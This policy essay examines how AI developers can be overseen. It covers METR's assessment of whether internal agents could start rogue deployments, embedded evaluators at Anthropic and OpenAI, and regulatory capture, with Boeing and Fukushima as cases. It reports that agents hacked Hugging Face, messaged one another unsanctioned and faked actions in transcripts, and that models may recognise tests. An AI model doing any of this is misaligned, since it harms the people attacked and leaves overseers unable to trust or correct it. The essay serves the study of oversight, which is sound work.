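If the law punishes only companies that knew about a fault, a company that doesn't look for faults pays no penalty and saves the $70 million. Raising the penalty for concealment from $1 million to $8 billion doesn't change this. It may even deter a company that would otherwise have looked, because its lawyers will warn that a bad result on file is now very dangerous.

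Lawmakers could instead penalize a company for harm regardless of what it knew. Suppose an undiscovered fault has a 20% chance of coming to light later. The company that doesn't look then has a 10% × 20% = 2% chance of paying, so the penalty has to reach $70 million / 2% = $3.5 billion before looking is cheaper. The penalty needed in practice would be lower, since a disaster would also hurt the company in other ways, but it would still be far above the fines in American state law.

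The usual remedy is a duty to investigate, with a penalty for failing to do so. This can be much cheaper to enforce, because a missing search is easier to detect than an undiscovered fault. If auditors notice a missing search nine times in ten, a fine of about $78 million is enough in this example. Companies could respond with cheap searches designed to find nothing, so the overseer would also have to check how well they searched.

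METR has proposed something similar. According to The Decoder, it wants AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations. The simplest way for an overseer to check such a log is to pick some alerts at random and trace each one to the decision that closed it. An auditor who did this at OpenAI at the end of June could have found the June 27 alert and asked why agents were messaging one another and who had agreed to let them continue.

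Auditors could also stage an incident without warning the staff on duty and time how long the news takes to reach someone who can stop the test. They could measure the result against OpenAI's stated plans. The company says it is building monitors that should alert its staff within 30 minutes of a severe incident, and that employees who can't respond fast enough should pause the work.

An overseer could estimate how many incidents everyone has missed by using a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose the company searches its transcripts and finds 40 incidents. The auditor searches the same transcripts independently and finds 30, of which 20 are on the company's list. The company found two-thirds of the auditor's incidents, so if it is equally good at finding the rest, its 40 are two-thirds of a total of 60. Together they found 50 different incidents, which leaves about 10 that both missed.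 The number missed is probably higher, because incidents that are hard for one to find tend to be hard for the other.

All of these checks depend on accurate records, which the developer may not be able to promise either. METR found that agents had faked some actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The examples it found were small and obvious experiments, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to spot. The monitoring would have to run somewhere the agents cannot reach.

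The duty would also have to cover models that a company never releases. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and Europe's incident-reporting rules may not apply to it. If the duty covered only products, a company could leave its most dangerous models unexamined without breaking any rule.

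An overseer that runs its own tests would need to accept the same duty. AISI has started to do so voluntarily. It is rechecking its old tests for misbehaviour that nobody noticed, and it plans to have METR review what went wrong in July.

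## What outside evaluators have been allowed to see and publish

An auditor needs internal access to a company to trace an alert to the person who dismissed it. In 2026 several American developers gave outside evaluators internal access, although no law required it. These arrangements are the most direct test so far of oversight by partnership, because the developers chose whom to invite and agreed to every condition.

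### The Frontier Risk Report

The broadest arrangement began in February, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot run by METR, the non-profit that later investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR's resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assesses whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent told to fix a bug might start copies of itself on idle chips and leave them running.

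Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The companies also shared unpublished information about what their models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its confidential facts METR could publish. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment, but had no right to approve it.

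METR sorted its evidence by means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would survive strong security and monitoring. It expected this to change substantially within months. The incidents at OpenAI supported that forecast. They began in mid-May, two months after METR's assessment period ended, so even a good inspection goes out of date quickly.

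METR could estimate part of the agents' means from public models, and it tested some of those models. But it needed the companies' help to judge the agents' opportunity, which depends on what the monitors cover and how staff respond to an alert. METR also drew on an exercise at Anthropic, proposed by an Anthropic employee, in which embedded testers attacked the systems that monitor the company's agents.

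The pilot's weakest term allowed a company to leave without any public explanation at any time before it approved what METR could disclose about it. If a fifth company had joined and then left after an embarrassing result, nobody outside the pilot would have known. The companies in the report may therefore not be typical, because those that stayed to the end may have had the least to fear.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

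METR's staff spent longer at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined training compute, staff surveys and test scores for released and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

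*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this rough estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

For an overseer, comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report may matter more than the estimate of how much AI speeds up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup in the public version but put it at less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less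 than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Anthropic had not lied, since 1.97 is less than two and the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But someone who read only the public version would have been less concerned than someone who read both. Testing a released model would not have revealed the difference between the two versions.

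METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its broadest conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR had publicly criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic relied on a small survey of its own staff. It also noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a separate review of the risk that the model would sabotage its users or developer, METR warned that the model might have recognised some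 of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, which would make the results less reliable.

In both reviews, as in the November one, METR criticized some of the reasoning but accepted the conclusion that the risk was low. That conclusion may have been right each time, but none of these reviews shows what would happen if METR told a company that a model was too dangerous to use.

### The September pledges

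After the summer's incidents, the developers promised outsiders much more access. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that called on the industry to slow down and proposed embedded evaluators as an early step. These are outside assessors with continuing access inside a developer, similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

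American bank supervisors have had similar access for decades. They keep examiners at the largest banks, where they read internal documents and question staff. The examiners have a legal right to be there, so a bank that dislikes their findings cannot remove them. The AI developers kept the power to withdraw the access they offered.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the best technical argument for letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Apollo studies whether AI models scheme, or covertly work against their developers. Outside evaluators used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious damage inside the company long before then. The danger also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which nobody can assess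 by questioning the model alone. And a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

The Hugging Face attack supports Apollo's case. An unreleased model did most of the damage, and OpenAI later found signs in its training records. An evaluator who waited for the finished product would have missed both the model and the signs. An outsider reading the training records in May would have had a chance to notice the signs, but might have missed them, as OpenAI's own staff did.

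Apollo Research also thinks a developer that doesn't want to publish its training data can let an independent group examine the data and publish only the conclusion. One group of specialists could serve several developers and learn from each. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can. An embedded evaluator therefore still needs the developer's engineers to explain what the records mean.

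More than 100 researchers and other specialists set out what would make such work credible in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want evaluators to have at least:

- independence from the developer, with full control over what they write and no payment that depends on their findings;
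- company from other evaluation groups with different expertise, and freedom to publish disagreements among them;
- freedom to publish their methods, findings and conditions of access, subject only to short, narrow redactions, and a direct line to the company's board;
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, with exceptions for customers' data.

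Even under these demanding conditions, the signatories regard embedded evaluation as an addition to public disclosure and access for other researchers. They want the conditions to be codified and enforced eventually, but so far each evaluator has had to negotiate its own.

### The agreements that followed

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees would work in its offices with access comparable to that of Anthropic's own staff, and the company could not veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

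This was a real improvement for METR. Five days later it published a review that it had begun under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to block the review's publication. Anthropic did not use that right and redacted nothing. An evaluator that sees more confidential material also has more that it cannot publish. The November assessment drew on much better access, but redactions removed most of its best evidence.

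Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It also wants evaluators to own no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture had already helped Anthropic sell its models to businesses, which appears to conflict with the open letter's condition that evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

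OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes giving them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Apollo will check whether training encouraged models to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice if they did. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will assess OpenAI's own alignment tests.

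The fourth group, Goodfire, studies the computations inside a model and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests it at least values its independence.

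Four of the year's arrangements differ as follows:

| | METR at four companies | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could internal agents start a rogue deployment? | Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research? | Do models try to subvert human control? | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests? |
| Length | One-month assessment window | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
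| Right to publish | Companies could not block the report | METR could publish its main conclusions freely | Two public reports | Editorial control, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redactions | Each company could remove its own confidential information | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
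| Company's control over access | A company could withdraw silently until it approved disclosures | METR had no unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models | Evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff it has not approved | OpenAI approves the evaluators and decides on requests for more access |

METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, though both companies supply computing resources. Nobody outside the companies can make them continue these arrangements. Kalkar and colleagues observe that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few developers, which largely decide what evaluators assess and what they may release.

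### What OpenAI's terms leave out

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible evaluators, but thinks the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary pledges from late September, and does not mention Altman's earlier promise. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the open letter two months earlier in a personal capacity. Transluce evidently decided that limited access was better than none.

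The limit on talking to staff may be the most serious. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing.

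Her objection applies well to the June alert at OpenAI. The logs can show that an agent sent a message, but an evaluator would want to read what staff wrote to one another, and then question them, to learn why they let the test go on.

OpenAI answers that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both sides may be right, since evaluators can have deep access to a model but very little access to the company's employees.

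Even if an employee speaks frankly, the public may not learn much. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if it establishes the fact independently, perhaps from the logs, or gets a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would learn that something was missing, but probably not what. The rule does protect OpenAI against gossip and honest mistakes, which is reasonable.

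Transluce is more restricted, because it may publish results only about released models, even though it will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack in an internal model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its complete report, but not Hugging Face. Transluce can disclose which access requests OpenAI turned down and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The two organisations intend to arrange broader access in early 2027.

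Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers usually give software companies this time, because announcing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The delay is harder to justify when the finding concerns management. If staff keep ignoring alerts, publishing this does little to help attackers and may prompt the company to fix the problem.

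### Access, evidence and METR's independence

An evaluator can work inside an AI company and still learn nothing useful. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence. If an evaluator spends a month inside a company and reports that its safety practices seemed good, readers gain little more than another opinion.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to confirm or refute them. One of the claims at OpenAI, for instance, is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. An evaluator can search the records for a counterexample and publish the result.

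In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, says she thinks it is too early to put most of the effort into verification. She argues that companies' claims about loss of control are mostly too vague to prove or disprove, and that none of them covers all the important questions. She would rather have evaluators form their own hypotheses, test them and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, and scientists outside the industry could check the evaluators' work.

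The disagreement is partly about timing. Apollo's method suits a company that has made a precise claim. It would not have found a danger the company had never thought to make a claim about, such as agents running a message board in a software store. Cotra's kind of investigation might have found it, but is harder to turn into a pass-or-fail standard that a regulator could enforce.

Her proposal would also help answer the most personal criticism of these arrangements, that METR is too close to the companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and much of its research depends on access and free model use supplied by the developers. One commenter on the Frontier Risk Report wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

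Much of the evidence for this criticism came from METR's own report. METR admits there that it depends on good working relationships with companies and that this affected its judgement about which redactions to resist. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR says it still stands by its conclusions, and that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

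The omissions are not obviously wrong, since any careful author drops claims that are weak and beside the point. But an evaluator that didn't need to be invited back might have kept some of those claims, and a buyer or regulator would want to know which of the four companies was the most careless.

However, METR has published unflattering findings about the developers that gave it access. It said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and later that its August wording was less informative than it could have been. It also described in detail how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR's partners also include the UK's AI Security Institute and the European Commission's AI Office. A wholly captive evaluator would probably have published milder findings, but the record is weaker evidence against subtler pressure, because outsiders cannot know which criticisms METR decided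 not to make.

Publishing more evidence would let readers judge for themselves, as Cotra wants, but METR needs the companies' consent to do that. Six weeks after her essay appeared on 25 September, METR had to publish its assessment of Anthropic without most of the best evidence.

### Reading the reports from abroad

A foreign government is in a worse position than the American public, because it has more reason to wonder whether the evaluator, the company and Washington are on the same side. It also cannot easily send its own official to check. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who enter its offices and can reject them on security grounds, so it would be very unlikely to admit a Chinese official.

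Imagine an official in Beijing who thinks there is a 30% chance that an American developer has a seriously dangerous model in its data centre. Suppose that a competent, honest evaluator clears 95% of safe models and mistakenly clears 20% of dangerous ones. If the official trusts the evaluator completely, a favourable report lowers his estimate to

0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 8%.

Now suppose he thinks there is an even chance that the evaluator would clear the company whatever it found. He would then expect a favourable report on 60% of dangerous models and 97.5% of safe ones. A favourable report that took the evaluator months of work would lower his estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous only to about 21%.

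An unfavourable report is much more persuasive. A captive evaluator would never write one, so it can only have come from an honest evaluator. The official's estimate rises to

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 87%,

and this is true however little he trusted the evaluator beforehand, as long as he thought it might be honest.

By this reasoning, a foreign government can put considerable weight on METR's finding that agents at four American companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, because none of those companies had an obvious reason to want it published. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is more ambiguous, since a rival government might suspect a boast to investors. Assurances that catastrophic risk was low are unlikely to persuade foreign governments while the companies can redact the evidence behind them.

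These evaluators also don't claim to look for everything a rival would worry about. METR will examine a training run that it and OpenAI chose together. None of the assessments, including this one, involves a search for training runs that a company has left out of its records, or for work in a military data centre. Every developer in these arrangements is American, so US officials learn nothing from these reports about what is happening inside a Chinese developer.

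## How partnership can turn into regulatory capture

An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may soften a report without being asked. Regulators with legal powers and large staffs have done much the same. Political scientists call this regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it by two conditions: industry influences policymakers, and the resulting policy harms the public interest. So lobbying that produces a good rule is not capture, nor is a bad rule that officials devised without industry influence.

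An overseer can lose its independence without taking a bribe, because it needs things that the company has, such as information. If an AI overseer hears about failed tests only from the developer's staff, those staff can influence its decisions by leaving things out.

An oversight body needs experts, and most of them work in the industry or could. One of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible specialists were independent of the industry. An official reviewing a lab's safety case may hope to work there in three years, and probably won't want its managers to remember her as difficult. Private evaluators face similar pressure because they can lose a contract or access, such as a desk in the company's office.

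An overseer's dependence on a company is hardest to notice when the company defines the problem. If the company's engineers choose the risks, write the tests and set the pass mark, an honest overseer can complete every check and still miss the risks the engineers left out. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue over technical details, where they have most of the statistics.

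Complacency can look like regulatory capture from outside, but it develops without anyone buying or flattering the overseer. After years of working with a company without an accident, the overseer gradually stops expecting one. The UK's AI Security Institute had nothing to sell, yet it kept giving agents internet access because it had accepted the risk with earlier models. Surprise drills might have helped, but a ban on taking industry jobs would not have.

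### Boeing's engineers and the FAA

The FAA has long let aircraft makers' own engineers do part of its certification work. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees could act on the agency's behalf, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first made Boeing responsible for 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91.

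Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a modest addition to an existing system. In 2016 its engineers extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings then triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

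A September 2020 investigation by the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX turned out to require simulator training. Minutes of a 2013 meeting show employees worrying that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and training. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system misfired, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a four-second response. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test pilot's response time, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

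In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him too, and a jury acquitted him.

Concealment explains only part of the failure. The FAA had also accepted an arrangement in which Boeing paid the people who were supposed to represent the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The House investigators also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers, for example over how well the MAX protected its rudder cables from engine debris.

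The FAA's handling of the first crash is harder to blame on Boeing's secrecy. By December 2018 the agency knew about MCAS, and its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and the second crash happened in March 2019.

Congress kept the FAA's delegation system but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA now individually approves the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and a manager who interferes with them can be fined. An AI overseer that let a developer's staff assess their own models would need at least these safeguards, plus a way for those staff to report to it without going through their managers.

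### What Japan's parliament found at Fukushima

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 sent a tsunami about 14 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which stood 10 metres above the sea. The plant lost nearly all its power, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor. The commission interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012.

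The commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the operator, TEPCO. It found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all electricity at the plant, but the regulators did not order protective measures and TEPCO did not take any. Earlier, the regulators had told power companies that they did not have to plan for a long loss of power, then asked the companies to write the justification.

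The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Its officials moved between regulating and promoting it, and retired civil servants from the ministry often joined power companies. The commission also thought the agency knew too little to challenge TEPCO. But when American regulators told the agency about emergency measures they had adopted after the attacks of September 2001, it did not pass them on to the operators. The commission believed those measures might have prevented the accident.

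Unlike the FAA, the Japanese regulator knew about the main hazard and did not act on it. TEPCO also withheld some information. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but the company gave the regulator that figure only four days before the disaster.

The plant's first reactor had run for almost forty years without a flood, which must have been reassuring. But if such a flood comes once a century on average, the chance of forty years without one is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. If it comes once in 10,000 years, the chance is 99.6%. Forty dry years therefore favour the safer estimate by a factor of only about 1.5. Regulators who treat such a record as proof of safety have become complacent, whether or not anybody has captured them.

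In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is outside the ministry, and restricted its staff from returning to jobs that promote nuclear power. New rules in 2013 required existing plants to meet higher standards for earthquakes and tsunamis before restarting. Most of the new regulator's staff came from the old one, which was probably unavoidable, since few other people in Japan knew how to inspect a reactor. The new regulator has still been much stricter than the old one. In 2024 it issued its first refusal under the new rules, blocking the restart of a reactor at Tsuruga because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

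### Studies of influence on AI policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with specialists in AI policy, mostly American. They included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, and nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most. These came up most often:

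| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding laboratories that cannot afford enough computing |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained a model |

Most of the specialists interviewed feared that company influence would produce weak rules or none, though most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Critics of AI regulation often warn that big companies want strict rules to keep out small ones, but a similar concern came up in only three interviews.

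The researchers conducted only seventeen interviews, chose participants partly through their own contacts, and may have prompted some answers with the table. The interviews also took place when the United States had hardly any AI rules to capture. They are good evidence of what specialists worried about in early 2024, but much weaker evidence of how well the methods worked.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles, 25 from their own collection and 75 from Reuters' coverage around three international AI summits. They found 249 instances. Companies and officials most often argued that regulation stifles innovation and that it amounts to red tape.

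Birhane and colleagues' total depends heavily on what they read and counted. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from their own collection but in only 3% of those from Reuters. Their list includes breaking copyright law and exaggerating what a product can do, which would not be capture by Wei and colleagues' definition. Two people labelled each of the 100 articles separately before agreeing on a final answer, and for 35 articles their first answers had nothing in common. The researchers say they did not measure whether any of this behaviour changed a regulation. Their list is more useful than their total, since an overseer could use it to check its own habits.

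### A simulated evaluator that sells its services

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to compare independent evaluators with paid ones, since the real AI industry can't be rerun under each arrangement. In the simulation, six fictional AI companies, an evaluator that publishes scores, a regulator, investors and customers interact over 40 simulated months. In some runs all decisions follow fixed rules, while in others language models decide for the companies, the investors and the regulator.

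The study modeled capture by turning the evaluator into a business. Companies could pay to submit several versions of a model and keep the best score, and those that paid got an early look at how new tests would be marked. Submitting several versions has a real precedent, since Meta privately tested 27 variants on a public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. A company that submits ten equally good versions can expect the best score, by luck alone, to be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

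The rule-based runs had suggested that customers would move towards companies that spent more on safety. But when language models made the decisions, an invented company called Apex gained about eight percentage points of market share while cutting the proportion of its budget spent on safety. Dave and colleagues think Apex gained share because it was well placed to use the extra submissions. Market concentration also fell, whereas it had risen in the rule-based runs.

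Language models were in charge in only two runs, compared with 30 that used fixed rules, so these reversals could be due to chance. In both language-model runs, the gap between published scores and what customers got widened slightly, as expected when companies can buy extra attempts. But the simulated evaluator sold product ratings, and a safety auditor who sells a single verdict might behave quite differently.

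### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026 will buy verdicts of that kind. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, promised President Trump four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. A committee of independent directors will receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes what they find.

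The Accord set no dates. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed some on 3 December, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Date | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
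| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that describes the last promise only as an aim. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31.

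The Accord names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026), so each company will hire its own. OpenAI already counts the four groups it invited in November as auditors. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write the standards. An auditor could find that a company's monitors meet the standard without having to report that the standard is too low. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight. A company that ignores the Accord faces no stated consequences, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

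The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and admired the industry's "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The Accord mentions that laws or regulations may follow.

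The Accord also has merits. Six rivals signed it ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, whereas the audits that Illinois requires will not start until 2028. Officials would also have struggled to write good technical standards in September, because none existed. The libertarian Cato Institute considers the Accord in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves questions open (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic and wants binding rules, called it "a start".

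Whether the Accord works as a start depends largely on who listens to the new safety teams. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems. An internal team would have found the problem but could have reported it only to those executives. The board committee is meant to give safety teams someone else to report to, and it is probably the most valuable part of the Accord if the directors are truly independent.

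Some of the sharpest criticism comes from auditors who want the work. Desai (2026), whose firm sells accredited AI assessments, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the AI auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor makes a similar plea for rules that would stop careless competitors from undercutting careful ones. Both have an obvious interest in such rules, but they also know how their market behaves.

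The companies ended up choosing the auditor, paying the bill and setting the standard, so the Accord creates good conditions for capture later. Calling the Accord itself a product of capture would be premature, because Trump had resisted new AI rules anyway and nobody knows whether Congress would have passed any.

### Remedies

The obvious way to make auditors independent of the developers they audit is to have someone else choose and pay them. Suppose an auditor earns $3 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If an honest but harsh report carries a 40% risk of losing the contract, it costs the auditor $6 million on average. That cost disappears if all developers pay into a common fund and a third party assigns the auditors.

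Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own environmental auditors, who reported a suspicious number of pollution readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment, run with the state regulator, that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less.

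The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to say how much the central fund would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Repeat measurements would be harder in AI, where two competent evaluators can reasonably disagree about whether a model is dangerous. A random draw also needs a decent number of qualified groups, but only a few organisations can currently assess the most advanced models.

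Companies that profit from choosing who evaluates them will also resist losing that choice. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities while the issuers paid them. After the crisis, the US Senate voted to have a board assign the agencies instead. The final law asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never adopted it.

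Cooling-off periods address the risk that officials will be lenient with a developer they hope to work for. A rule might bar an official from working for a developer for two years after she last assessed it. If she earns $150,000 a year and the developer would pay her $1 million, the rule costs her up to $1.7 million. It removes a reason to be lenient, but it also gives talented engineers a good reason never to join the overseer. A ban that covered only the companies she had personally assessed would cost her less. So would paying her during the wait, as some banks and hedge funds do with departing staff.

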